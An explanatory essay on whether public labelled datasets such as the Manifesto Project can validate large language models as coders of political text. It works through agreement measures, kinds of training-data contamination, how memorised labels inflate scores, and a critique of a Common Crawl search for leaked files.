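# Public labelled datasets as validation data for LLM text annotation: contamination, memorisation and the burden of evidence

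## What does it mean to validate a language model as a coder of political text?

Political scientists often turn text into data by dividing party manifestos, speeches or news reports into units and giving each unit a label from a fixed set of categories, such as "welfare state expansion" or "law and order". This is called coding, or annotation, and a codebook defines the categories and explains how to apply them. For decades, trained people did this work by hand. Researchers now give much of it to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on enormous amounts of text and can follow written instructions.

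A model's labels are only useful if the model codes well, and whoever claims that it does (the validator) has to offer evidence. Usually the validator runs the model over texts that people have already coded and counts how often the labels match. These texts and their human labels are the validation data. The target corpus is the set of texts that the researcher wants coded and that have no labels yet. The score on the validation data matters only as a guide to how well the model will code the target corpus.

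Public datasets are attractive for validation because experts have already labelled them and they are free. But LLMs are trained on text collected from the web, which may include these datasets. A model trained on the labels could reproduce them without doing any coding, and a high score would then be weak evidence of how well it codes texts that nobody has coded. The Manifesto Project, an academic database of coded party manifestos, is a good place to study the problem because researchers use it heavily and some of its parts are more public than others.

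### From codebook to score

Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, show what such a prompt looks like. It opens with an instruction ("You're an expert political scientist"), then lists every category with its label, a definition, notes on what to include and leave out, and sometimes examples. The text to be coded comes next, followed by a reminder to answer with one label. A script then takes the first string in the model's output that matches a valid label. One of their datasets covers political violence in Pakistan. For a news report about schoolboys whose demonstration ended in scuffles and firing at a barricade, Mistral-7B returned "violent political demonstration" and an unrequested explanation.

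This is zero-shot coding, in which the prompt contains no coded examples beyond those in the codebook. In few-shot coding, the researcher adds some. For example, Nikolaev and Papay (2025), in *Strategies for political-statement segmentation and labelling in unstructured text*, put thirty labelled manifesto snippets before the one to be coded.

The codebook matters because its categories are narrower than the everyday words that name them. In one case Halterman and Keith examined by hand, a manifesto passage called for more education funding and the model answered "welfare, positive (or education, positive)". That answer is reasonable in ordinary speech, but the codebook excludes education from the welfare category. Validators can use human labels to catch such errors, provided the human coders followed the codebook.

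The simplest score is accuracy, the share of texts on which model and human labels match. It is misleading when some categories are much more common than others. Suppose people labelled 90 sentences "economy" and 10 "welfare". Model A labels every sentence "economy". Model B finds 6 of the 10 welfare sentences but also mislabels 6 economy sentences as "welfare". Both models are 90 percent accurate, but Model A is useless for telling the two categories apart.

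The F1 score looks at one category at a time and combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's "welfare" labels that are right, which for Model B is 6 out of 12, or 0.5. Sensitivity is the share of the true welfare sentences that the model finds, here 6 out of 10, or 0.6. (Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall", a word that in debates about memorisation has quite another meaning: answering from what the model stored in training.) F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

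F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

That comes to 0.55 for Model B on welfare. To get one figure for the whole task, researchers average F1 over the categories, weighting them either equally or by size.

Cohen's kappa starts from a different worry, that two coders will agree on many items by luck. If p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each coder uses each label, then

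kappa = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Model B assigns "welfare" 12 times in 100 and the human coders 10 times, so chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.804. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.804) / 0.196, or 0.49. For Model A, chance agreement and observed agreement are both 0.90, so kappa is zero.

| Measure | Model A (always "economy") | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
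| F1 for "welfare" | 0 | 0.55 |
| F1, plain average | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| F1, weighted by category size | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.49 |

The weighted F1 barely separates the two, which is worth remembering, since many papers report that version.

In practice, percent agreement can be much higher than kappa. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two language models coded the same 62,096 chatbot answers and agreed on 97 percent of them, but kappa was only 0.60 because the category of interest covered about one answer in twenty. Benoit's (2011) lecture slides on content analysis, *Day 3*, give a toy example with a larger gap, in which two coders agree on six articles out of ten and kappa is 0.09. *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use* reports a convention from content analysis that a kappa above 0.8 indicates good reliability and one between 0.68 and 0.8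 allows tentative conclusions.

Manifestos are a hard case on any of these measures. Halterman and Keith's best zero-shot result on them was a weighted F1 of 0.21, against 0.03 for always guessing the most common category. Mistral-7B scored 0.15, and its F1 was zero on 24 of the 51 categories in the evaluation data. These models were small even in 2024 and are far behind current ones. The variation across categories is the more lasting lesson, because a single overall score can hide complete failure on the category a researcher is studying.

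### Why the test has to be unseen

An old rule in machine learning is that a model should never be tested on the examples it learned from. A program that only stored each training text with its answer would get a perfect score on those texts and be useless on new ones. Researchers therefore split their labelled data before they start. Halterman and Keith used 70 percent for training and 15 percent as a development set to use along the way, and held back the last 15 percent as a test set.

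Researchers who trained their own models could keep the training and test data separate themselves. With an LLM, somebody else trained the model before the researcher split the data. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, point out that developers now crawl the internet for trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which makes it very hard to know whether a given dataset was among them. If a model is closed, meaning its weights and training data are not published, outsiders cannot search for the dataset at all. Developers can also fail to exclude test data. Sainz and colleagues recall that a bug in a filtering script let several test sets into GPT-3's training data, and that OpenAI stopped evaluating GPT-4 on a benchmark called BIG-bench after parts of it got mixed into the training set.

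Test data can also enter a model after its main training. Developers fine-tune models on further examples, and some use what people type into a released product to improve it. A researcher who sends labelled test items to a commercial model may therefore be supplying training data for its next version.

### What the Manifesto Project collects

The Manifesto Project has coded election programmes since 1979. Merz, Regel and Lewandowski (2016), who are members of the project, describe how it works in *The Manifesto Corpus*. The project covers more than 50 countries, from 1945 or the first democratic election onwards, and includes every party with at least one seat in parliament (two seats in young democracies and very fragmented party systems). Where a party published no programme, the project uses a substitute such as a leader's speech.

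The coders are country experts, usually political scientists who are native speakers of the language. They first split the programme into quasi-sentences, each of which is a whole sentence or part of one and makes one statement. Benoit shows the procedure on an old manifesto of New Zealand's National Party. "National supports a policy of full employment and the dignity of labour" becomes two units, with the cut before "and". The project's answer key puts the first under 408 (economic goals) and the second under 701 (favourable mentions of labour groups). The next sentence, which rejects unemployment as a tool of economic management, also goes under 701, though a reasonable person could have chosen 408 again.

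Merz and colleagues count 56 categories, each with a three-digit code whose first digit gives the policy domain. Many come in pairs for and against, such as 607 and 608 for multiculturalism. Category 504, welfare state expansion, covers favourable mentions of any public social service or social security scheme, but not education. Studies do not all use the same number of categories. Halterman and Keith list 142 classes, because later versions of the codebook subdivide some of the originals, while *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which uses manifesto coding as one of its test tasks for LLMs, merges categories that differ only in stance, leaving 46. Scores on different versions of the task are therefore not directly comparable.

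Most users of the project never look at single quasi-sentences. They want the left-right index, known as RILE, which Nikolaev and Papay write as

RILE = (R − L) / (R + L + O)

where R and L are the numbers of statements in categories that the project groups as right and left, and O is the number of all the others. A manifesto with 60 right, 40 left and 100 other statements scores 0.10, or 10 on the usual scale from −100 to 100. Mistakes can cancel out in such an index. Nikolaev and Papay's main model had a weighted F1 of only about 0.41 for finding and labelling statements, and yet the RILE scores computed from its labels had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the official ones. Validating a model for sentence codes and validating it for party positions are therefore separate jobs.

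"The Manifesto data are public" can mean several things, and the differences matter for what a model could have seen.

Parties publish their manifestos on their websites, and the codebook is also public. Volkens (2002) published an early edition of the rules, *Manifesto Coding Instructions*, as an open discussion paper, and an American university's site hosts a copy of the Manifesto Research Group's *Standard Coding Categories Used to Code Party Election Programmes* (2025).

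The main dataset is a table with one row per manifesto that gives the share of the text in each category. Volkens, Krause and colleagues (2019) offer an older version, *Manifesto Project Main Dataset (Party Preferences)*, in formats that include csv and Excel. It covers 4,456 manifestos from 1,133 parties. *Large Language Model Hacking* gives a direct link to the csv file of the 2024 version.

The codes of individual quasi-sentences are less directly accessible. According to Lewandowski's guide to the project's own software, *Working with the manifestoR package* (2016, updated May 2024), users need an account and a personal key to download them through the project's programming interface. The account is free. Nikolaev and Papay also link to a copy of the subset they used in an open repository. Later evidence will have to show whether any crawler has collected these labels.

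Sentence-level codes are unavailable for many older manifestos. Merz and colleagues explain that before 2009, coders wrote their codes in the margins of printed copies and reported only the totals. In Lewandowski's guide, a search for Belgium returned 194 entries, of which 48 had digital codes.

### How far the human coders agree

A validator who compares a model with these labels is nearly always comparing it with one person. As Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011) note in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, almost every manifesto is coded once, by a single coder. They asked trained coders to code sample manifestos afresh, and compared the results with each other and with the project's published codings. They concluded that misclassification is "a serious and systemic problem" and that the project should simplify its scheme significantly.

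According to Benoit's slides, the test coders had worked for the project, and the text was an example from the project's own coding instructions, already divided into quasi-sentences. This made the task easier than ordinary coding. In one test, the manifesto scored 25.2 on the left-right index under the official coding, while the median test coder's score was 5.96. When coders divided a single document into quasi-sentences themselves, their counts had a standard deviation of 19.

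The project's team takes a milder view, and Merz and colleagues credit coder training, with extensive feedback from a supervisor, for an acceptable level of reliability. Part of the dispute is over what to measure. Benoit notes that the reliability figure in the project's dataset is a correlation between a coder's category percentages on a training document and those of a master version. Two coders can produce the same percentages and still disagree about many sentences. The retests are the relevant evidence for validation that compares labels sentence by sentence, though they covered only a few English-language texts and are now about fifteen years old. Halterman and Keith checked 62 manifesto items by hand and judged the official label wrong in 8 percent of them.

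Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, treat reliability as a precondition of validity: if coders are inconsistent, their labels cannot show that a scheme captures anything real. Inconsistency also limits how closely an LLM can match published labels through good coding alone. Suppose every quasi-sentence has one right category, and each coder finds it seven times in ten, with mistakes scattered at random. Two coders will both be right on 49 percent of the items, so they agree on about half. A flawless coder would match the published label 70 percent of the time. A model can therefore agree with the labels more often than a second person would, without having memorised them. A 95 percent match, however, would need another explanation, such as memory of the labels or a pattern in the coders' errors that the model has learned.

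### Guidelines, texts and labels

Contamination is the presence of validation data in a model's training data. Sainz and colleagues distinguish three kinds, depending on whether the training data included the annotation guidelines, the raw text or the annotations.

Guideline contamination means that the model has seen the codebook. This is close to certain for the Manifesto Project, given how many copies are online. It is also fairly harmless here, because the validator usually puts the codebook in the prompt anyway, and any prior knowledge of the rules will help the model just as much on the target corpus. Sainz and colleagues are more wary, because detailed guidelines contain examples. Their concern applies to the Manifesto Project, whose coding instructions include sample text. A model that has seen these instructions may also have seen some coded sentences.

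Text contamination means that the model was trained on the texts but not their labels. Sainz and colleagues' standard example is a dataset built from Wikipedia, which nearly every LLM trains on. Manifestos on party websites are a similar case, and Halterman and Keith assume that both the manifestos and the codebook are likely to be in the training data. How much that helps a model is less clear. It might recognise a passage as coming from a Green party, for example, and so be more likely to choose environmental categories. The model will have the same advantage if the target corpus consists of other well-known manifestos, but not if it consists of local party leaflets or interview transcripts.

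Label contamination, where the training data included the labels linked to their texts, is the serious kind. Sainz and colleagues argue that it completely invalidates an experiment if it affects the test portion of a dataset, but only rules out claims about zero-shot or few-shot ability if it affects the training portion. This distinction is hard to apply to the Manifesto Project because researchers draw their own splits. Halterman and Keith split at random and Nikolaev and Papay by country, so any coded quasi-sentence that leaked could be in someone's test set. Halterman and Keith consider the manifestos the most exposed of their three datasets, but justify using them by citing the registration requirement and the low scores.

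The table of category shares does not fit neatly under any of the three headings. It does not link labels to sentences, so a model that had memorised every row would still have to code a quasi-sentence by other means. But if a validator asks a model to place parties on the left-right scale, the answers can be calculated directly from the table, which anyone can download without an account.

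## Why might a public labelled dataset overstate how well a model codes?

Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, advises researchers to avoid public databases as validation data, and gives the Manifesto Project Database as his example. The paper is a short guide for social scientists, and the warning takes up one paragraph of it. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

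1. A validation score is useful only as a guide to how well the model will code the target corpus.
2. LLMs train on so much text that a researcher should assume they have seen nearly anything public, including databases of labelled texts.
3. A model that has trained on such a database may reproduce its labels instead of coding the texts.
4. Nobody has published labels for the target corpus, so the model has none to reproduce there.
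5. Therefore the model's score on a public database may be higher than its accuracy on the target corpus, and the database is not a reliable means of validation.

Törnberg argues that a good score on the manifesto codes cannot rule out memorisation, but he does not claim that any model has memorised them. He thinks LLMs have probably seen the database, but he does not test whether they have or whether they reproduce the labels. These two claims need separate evidence, because a model can train on material and still be unable to reproduce it.

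He argues that contamination does no harm if the target corpus was also in the training data. He also thinks people often overstate the risk, because an LLM learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text and may well not have memorised the columns of a CSV file. Even so, he puts the burden of evidence on the validator.

Practice since then has been mixed. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) tells researchers to keep even their own data and labels private until the annotation experiment is over. But *Right Domain, Wrong Code* (2026) builds an LLM benchmark, ManifestoBench, from the public manifesto labels. It covers 513 manifestos from 2018 to 2025, in 32 languages and from 48 countries.

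### What recall adds to a score

Suppose a model recalls the labels of some validation items and codes the rest from the text. Let m be the recalled share, r the model's accuracy on the recalled items, and a its accuracy when it codes. Then

observed accuracy = m·r + (1 − m)·a

With m = 0.3, r = 1 and a = 0.65, the score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.755. On a target corpus of the same kind, where there are no labels to recall, the model would get 0.65. The inflation is the difference between the two:

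m·r + (1 − m)·a − a = m(r − a)

Here that is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, or ten and a half percentage points.

The validator sees only the score, and very different models can produce the same one (the table assumes r = 1):

| Recalled share (m) | Accuracy by coding (a) | Observed accuracy | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.755 | 0.105 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.755 | 0.255 |

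Memorisation can also reverse the ranking of two models. A model that has memorised nothing and codes at 0.70 would score lower on the public data than the model in the middle row, even though it is better for the target corpus. Any benchmark that compares LLMs on published labels, including ManifestoBench, carries this risk.

The inflation is largest for models that code badly, but with manifestos it may persist even as models improve. If human coders find the right category seven times in ten, a flawless coder will match about 70 percent of the published labels, while a model that has memorised the labels can match all of them, including the mistakes. The gap between r and a then stays at 0.3 or more, unless the model has learned the pattern in the coders' errors.

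All this assumes that the recalled items are as hard as the rest. If they aren't, the a in m(r − a) has to be the accuracy the model would have reached on the recalled items by coding them. With m still at 0.3 and accuracy on the other items still at 0.65, the observed score is 0.755 whether the recalled items are easy or hard. But recall adds only 0.03 to that score if they are easy and the model would have coded 90 percent of them correctly anyway, and 0.18 if they are hard and it would have coded 40 percent correctly.

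Researchers who can search a model's training data can estimate the inflation by removing contaminated items and measuring how far the score falls. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) did this for 13 benchmarks and seven models in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*. Their "estimated performance gain" is the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the clean part. It equals m(r − a) if the items they flag as contaminated are exactly the ones the model recalls and are of average difficulty. For the largest model, the gain was 18 points on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. On two other benchmarks, up to about half the items overlapped with the training data, but no model gained measurably. The share of items a model recalls can therefore be much smaller than the share that appears in its training data.

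The assumption about difficulty can fail. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that about 29 percent of the items in PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, overlapped with the training data. GPT-3 scored 3 points lower without them, but a model 25 times smaller, with far less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. The researchers suspected that the overlapping items were easier, though they could not prove it. The manifesto sentences that a model is most likely to have memorised may also be atypical. Some are worked examples in the project's coding instructions, whose writers presumably chose them to illustrate a rule.

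Törnberg's point about CSV files implies that m is small. That is plausible for a table of numbers that appears once on the web, but training on next-word prediction does not in itself prevent a model from memorising labels. If a file puts each quasi-sentence just before its code, predicting what follows the sentence means predicting the code. Models have also memorised some public tables, and *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) reports inflated scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on those tables.

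### Seen texts and seen labels

Törnberg has a good reason for his other qualification, that contamination is harmless if the training data also include the target corpus. Judging the ideology behind a social media post may require knowledge of what the parties stood for at the time, so researchers often want the training data to cover the period they study. For validation, the training data need to cover the validation texts and the target texts equally well.

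Suppose a model codes familiar texts with 70 percent accuracy and unfamiliar ones with 65 percent. If all the validation texts are familiar, it scores 70 percent. That score is correct for a target corpus of familiar texts, but 2.5 percentage points too high for one where only half are familiar. Törnberg therefore recommends validating seen and unseen texts separately when the model has seen only some of them.

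The advantage from having seen a particular text also appears to be small. Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, gave two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, extra training on unlabelled texts before teaching them each of 25 text classification tasks. The texts came either from the test set or from a separate sample of the same kind. The extra training raised accuracy by about 2 to 6 points on average, but using texts from the test set made no consistent difference. The average gap between the two conditions was under half a point in every set-up, with one condition ahead on 12 tasks and the other on 13. A zero-shot experiment with Mistral 7B also showed no sign of inflated scores. These models are small by current standards, and a larger one might benefit more from having seen a text.

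In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) used machine translation to compare the effects of leaked texts and leaked answers. They removed test items that they found in the training data, about a tenth of the total, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They then continued training from intermediate versions of each model, mixing in the remaining test items as source sentences, as translations, or as pairs of the two. The pairs raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points in BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a reference translation. Hardly any of this gain came from better translation, since the improvement was up to 26 points larger on the leaked test than on a clean one from the following year. When only the source sentences had leaked, the improvements on the two tests barely differed. The size of the effect may not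 transfer to coding, because a translation is a whole sentence and a manifesto code is three digits. The contrast between leaked texts and leaked answers still supports Törnberg's qualification as far as it concerns texts.

This qualification cannot apply to leaked labels, because the target corpus has no labels for the model to have seen. Recalling labels would help equally on the validation data and the target corpus only if somebody had already coded the target corpus and published the result, in which case the researcher would have little need for a model. With the Belgian manifestos, for instance, a researcher might validate a model on the 48 that have digital codes and then use it to code sentences in the rest. Even if the model had seen all the manifestos, and familiarity with the texts helped equally in both groups, the validation score could still be too high, because sentence-level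 codes were available for only the 48.

Törnberg advises validating seen and unseen texts separately and, "for the same reason", avoiding public databases. The reason is broadly the same, since in both cases the model has an advantage on the validation data that it will lack elsewhere. But a researcher can deal with uneven familiarity by choosing validation texts from the same sources and years as the target corpus, whereas leaked labels remain a problem however closely the texts match.

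The distinction between texts and labels is not always clear. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) counts as contamination any leak that gives a signal for the correct label of at least one test item. This would include a newspaper article that quotes a manifesto sentence and calls it a promise to expand the welfare state, even though the article contains no official code. But journalists also write about uncoded manifestos, so the model may have the same help on the target corpus, and Törnberg's qualification can apply.

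### The econometric version

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) analyse the problem formally for economists in *Large Language Models*. They treat the LLM as a black box and ask what conditions its output must meet before a researcher can rely on it. These conditions depend on whether the researcher wants to predict something or measure it.

In a prediction problem, the researcher uses a text to forecast something outside it, such as whether a bill will pass. The model's average error on the researcher's texts is a fair guide to its error in general if and only if there is no training leakage. For each text i, let q<sub>i</sub> be the probability that it has the training status it actually has (in the training data or not), and let q<sub>i|D</sub> be the same probability once we know that the researcher picked the text. The condition is

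E[ Σ (q<sub>i|D</sub> / q<sub>i</sub> − 1) × loss<sub>i</sub> ] = 0

where the sum runs over the researcher's texts and loss<sub>i</sub> is the model's error on text i. The term in round brackets is zero when the researcher's choice of a text gives no information about whether the model trained on it. If the chosen texts are likelier than others to be in the training data, and the model does better on such texts, the average error comes out too low. Ludwig and colleagues compare this to omitted variable bias in a regression, where the omitted variable is what the developer put into the training data.

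A researcher can meet the condition by testing a model with fixed, published weights on documents written after its release, or by using confidential documents that never circulated. The researcher can also draw the evaluation texts at random from a complete corpus, because the draw then cannot depend on what the developer collected.

This is close to Törnberg's qualification and has the same limit. A random sample of the Manifesto Project's coded sentences supports conclusions about those sentences, some of which the model may have memorised along with their codes. The sample contains none of the uncoded sentences that the researcher wants to know about.

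Ludwig and colleagues also tested GPT-4o for leakage by giving it the descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress and asking whether each had passed. It was right about the House of Representatives 91.2 percent of the time, which they attributed to leakage. But only 7.4 percent of the bills passed the House, so always predicting failure would have been right 92.6 percent of the time. In a more convincing test, they gave GPT-4o the first half of each description, and it completed 344 of them word for word, so it had almost certainly memorised those texts. This does not show whether it had also memorised the policy topics that trained annotators had assigned to the same bills.

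Coding manifestos is a measurement problem, which Ludwig and colleagues call an estimation problem. The researcher has a trusted procedure for labelling texts, such as careful reading by an expert, but cannot afford to apply it to every text. Ludwig and colleagues prove that LLM labels can replace the expert's in every possible analysis only if the two match on every text. High accuracy is not enough, because the remaining errors may be related to what the researcher is comparing. Their remedy is to apply the trusted procedure to a random sample of the researcher's own dataset, measure the model's errors there and subtract their effect.

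Suppose an LLM labels 30 percent of the sentences in left-wing manifestos as "welfare" and 15 percent of those in right-wing ones, a difference of 15 percentage points. A hand-coded random sample shows that the model overuses the category by 4 points on the left and underuses it by 1 point on the right. Its errors account for 5 of the 15 points, so the corrected difference is 10.

Now suppose the researcher takes the hand codes from a public database instead, and the model recalls 30 percent of them perfectly. If those items are otherwise typical, the model's apparent errors shrink from 5 points to 3.5, and the corrected difference is 11.5 points. The researcher believes the correction has removed the bias, but 1.5 points of it remain.

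The correction works well with clean data. Ludwig and colleagues ran simulations on samples of 5,000 bills, treating 250 in each as hand-coded, with four OpenAI models and a range of prompts. The uncorrected estimates were often badly biased, while the corrected ones were close to the truth. The topic codes came from a public database, so the models may have recalled some of them. But the 250 bills were a random part of each sample, so any recall would have affected the other bills to the same extent and cannot explain why the correction worked. Recall could still make the LLM labels look more useful than they would be on bills without public codes.

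### When nothing has leaked

A score can fail to carry over even if the model has recalled nothing, because the target corpus may be harder to code than the validation data. If a<sub>T</sub> is the model's accuracy on the target corpus, the whole gap is

observed accuracy − a<sub>T</sub> = m(r − a) + (a − a<sub>T</sub>)

In the running example, if the model scores 0.58 on the target corpus, the public dataset overstates its performance by 0.175. Recall accounts for 0.105 of this gap, and the greater difficulty of the target corpus accounts for 0.07.

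A model may code a public dataset better than a researcher's own texts because the two are different kinds of text. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) classifies speeches from 28 European parliaments by policy topic. A small model trained on speeches labelled by an LLM did better on parliamentary text than existing models trained on human-labelled texts of other kinds. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) applies one scoring method to 18 British manifestos and 36 European Parliament speeches about coal subsidies, and reports that the speeches are harder. Other differences could also explain that result, because the speeches were in several languages and their benchmark came from crowd workers, while the manifestos' benchmark came from experts.

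The other cause is missing knowledge of recent events. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a fact "drifted" if the correct answer has changed since the model's training cutoff, for example because an office has a new holder. A model that codes a speech about "the minister's plan" may link the plan to the wrong minister. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested models from April and May 2024 on party positions for the European election that June. The positions may have appeared too late for the training data, which could partly explain why the Llama model did badly on direct questions about them.

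These problems need different remedies. Fresh, private labels for a set of manifestos would remove recall from the score, but would not show how well the model codes speeches. Public labels for parliamentary speeches would test the model on speeches, but recall could still raise the score. Missing knowledge is harder to tell apart from recall. The model has seen neither the labels for texts from after its training cutoff nor any account of the events, and either gap can lower its accuracy. A coder needs little knowledge of current affairs to classify a sentence in favour of full employment, so a sharp fall in accuracy on such sentences would point more towards recall.

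## Are the labels of public political datasets in the training data?

A model can recall the Manifesto Project's codes only if its training data contained them. Outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's training data, but they can search Common Crawl, one of its most likely sources. Common Crawl is a non-profit that copies web pages on a huge scale and publishes them in regular releases. Most LLM developers have used these releases.

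### A search of Common Crawl

In *Online Appendix for Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues searched these releases for four datasets: the Manifesto Project's; the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES), in which experts place parties on scales; the True European Voter (TEV), which pools national voter surveys; and the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems (CSES), an election study. They had asked LLMs which of two European parties was further right, giving little more than the parties' names, and wanted to know whether the models could have been trained on the scores used to check the answers.

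Di Leo and colleagues searched 103 Common Crawl releases from 2014 to 2024, whereas an earlier check by Bisbee and colleagues had looked for one American election study in a single release. Common Crawl publishes an index of the addresses its crawler tried, with the date, file type and server response for each. Di Leo and colleagues queried this index for links to data files and documents, in formats such as .csv, .dta (Stata), .sav (SPSS) and .pdf, and left out ordinary web pages. For links ending in .csv or .dta, they also extracted archived records to check their contents.

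Their results come to this, counting each successful fetch separately even if the crawler fetched the same file more than once:

| Dataset | PDFs fetched | Data files fetched | Data-file requests that failed or were redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto Project | 198 | 6 .dta, 2 .sav | 0 |
| CHES | 75 | 51 .dta | 206 |
| CSES | 1,940 | 0 | 0 |
| TEV | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Di Leo and colleagues conclude that the risk of contamination is minimal. They write that most of the links led to codebooks and other documentation, and that the .csv and .dta links "were either redirects or were inaccessible".

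That description fits most of the CHES requests but not those for the Manifesto Project. Di Leo and colleagues' own table shows no failed requests for Manifesto Project data files and marks all eight fetches as data accessed. It also lists three requests for .dta files to which the server replied that nothing had changed since an earlier visit. Di Leo and colleagues cite these replies as a sign that the files were "largely supplementary or previously cached resources". But a crawler that receives this reply probably already has a copy of the file.

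They also write that most of the accessible files held metadata or codebook information. That may be true of the six .dta files, but they do not name those files, and the manual check they describe did not cover .sav files. The accessible files could include the project's main dataset, which Volkens and colleagues offer in both Stata and SPSS formats. Its presence would matter little for sentence coding but would be the worst case for Di Leo and colleagues, because it contains the left-right scores they used as a benchmark.

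They discount the 51 CHES files partly because the crawler fetched them all in 2017, whereas OLMo, a model with published training data, drew on Common Crawl releases from May 2020 to June 2023. By the same reasoning, the Manifesto Project files look more likely to be in the training data. The crawler fetched the .dta files between 2019 and 2022 and the .sav files between 2020 and 2022, so at least one fetch of each type falls in OLMo's period.

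OLMo was also unsuitable for the main study because it did not follow the instructions in the prompt. Di Leo and colleagues' results come from models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, whose training data are not public. For those models, a search of Common Crawl shows only what the developers could have used.

### Gaps in the search

The search may have missed some files on the project's own site. Di Leo and colleagues print an example script that searches for addresses beginning with manifesto-project.wzb.eu. The supplemental material to *Swimming with the Tide?* (Blokker, Dayanik and colleagues, 2020) directs users to manifestoproject.wzb.eu, without the hyphen, and the printed query would miss anything the crawler had saved under that address. The script also records zero links whenever a query produces no output file, so a failed query could be mistaken for one that found no links. No dataset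 has an entry from before 2017, although more than a quarter of the releases listed in the script are older than that. The crawler may not have reached the files before then, but a fault in the search could also explain the gap.

Copies on other sites are a bigger gap and the more likely source of sentence-level codes. Nikolaev and Papay link to a copy in an open repository. Halterman and Keith deposited their study's data and code on Harvard Dataverse, a public research archive, and the deposit may include the coded manifesto sentences they downloaded.

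A smaller piece of evidence comes from *graphseg*, a repository on Hugging Face, the most widely used site for sharing models and datasets. According to a note in the repository, its owners removed a manifesto dataset "with classification labels" and put the raw text in its place. The note does not identify who made the labels, but it shows that labelled manifestos can stay in a public repository until someone removes them, by which time a crawler may have copied them.

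A public R package, described in RDocumentation's *data_corpus_MPexamples*, includes the 1983 manifesto of Britain's Liberal-SDP Alliance and the 1972 manifesto of the New Zealand National Party, both divided into the project's human-coded quasi-sentences. Both come from worked examples in a 2006 book. They are poor choices for validation because the project has used them to teach its scheme and others have republished them.

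Some labelled manifestos online carry labels other than the project's codes. *data_corpus_manifestosentsUK* contains British manifesto sentences that crowd workers sorted into economic policy, social policy and other. *Populism-LLM*, on Hugging Face, contains scores that three LLMs gave 3,327 manifestos on twelve dimensions of populism and liberalism, with a verbatim quotation to support each score. A model could not learn the project's three-digit codes from either dataset. But *Populism-LLM* creates a new problem for studies that measure populism in manifestos and treat agreement between models as evidence of accuracy. A later model may agree with the earlier ones because it trained on their answers.

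A file can also be in Common Crawl without reaching a model. Stata and SPSS files are binary and turn into gibberish when read as text, so a developer who wants readable prose has good reason to discard them. This makes the eight Manifesto Project files less worrying than they first appear. A .csv file is plain text, so a single one in a code repository could matter more than all the Stata files in the table if it pairs quasi-sentences with their codes.

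The coded samples in the project's instructions are labels, so the PDFs deserve more attention than Di Leo and colleagues give them. Their paper treats codebooks and documentation as harmless because these are not raw data, which is reasonable for party-level scores. The samples are too few to inflate a validation score much, unless the validator happened to test on the same texts.

### Routes that bypass the crawl

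According to Di Leo and colleagues, 2,415 billion of the 3,084 billion tokens in OLMo's training corpus came from Common Crawl. A search of Common Crawl alone would therefore have missed more than a fifth of the corpus. Developers of closed models can also buy or license collections that never appear on the open web. Social-science archives and publishers hold plenty of labelled text, and outsiders cannot know which of it a developer has obtained.

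Labels can also enter during fine-tuning, when developers train a model on examples of tasks with correct answers. Halterman and Keith quote the most detailed description they could find of Mistral-7B's fine-tuning data, "instruction datasets publicly available on the Hugging Face repository". The developers did not list the datasets. Anyone can turn a coded dataset into such examples by putting the codebook and a sentence in the question and the official code in the answer. Training on these examples would be a serious form of label contamination, because the validator would later test the model on the same task.

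Researchers can also leak labels through their own prompts. Balloccu and colleagues pointed this out in 2024, after many researchers had run public test sets through ChatGPT. Few-shot prompts contain labels, and so do prompts to which researchers have added the correct answers for items the model got wrong. Whether these labels reach a later model depends on the provider's terms for the type of account, which have changed over time. Researchers who run a model on their own computer don't send the labels to a provider.

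### Does restricted access keep labels out?

Many researchers who worry about contamination say that their data were behind a barrier. The strength of this argument depends on what the barrier blocks and whether the same labels are available elsewhere without it.

Halterman and Keith use it for all three of their datasets, but the three cases are quite different. Their claim about the manifestos is the most modest and rests partly on the registration requirement. A crawler that follows links will not create an account and request a key, so the requirement is good evidence that Common Crawl did not collect the codes from the project's own interface. However, a registered user could still post a copy elsewhere.

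The project's terms discourage that to some extent. The University of Stuttgart's *DEmaNet*, which adds labels for political claims to German manifestos, explains that it may not distribute the unannotated text. It provides its annotations with a script that downloads the manifestos from the project and joins the two on the user's computer. A crawler that copies its page gets the annotations without the sentences they belong to. The registration argument would be strong if everyone worked like this, but Nikolaev and Papay's copy is openly available.

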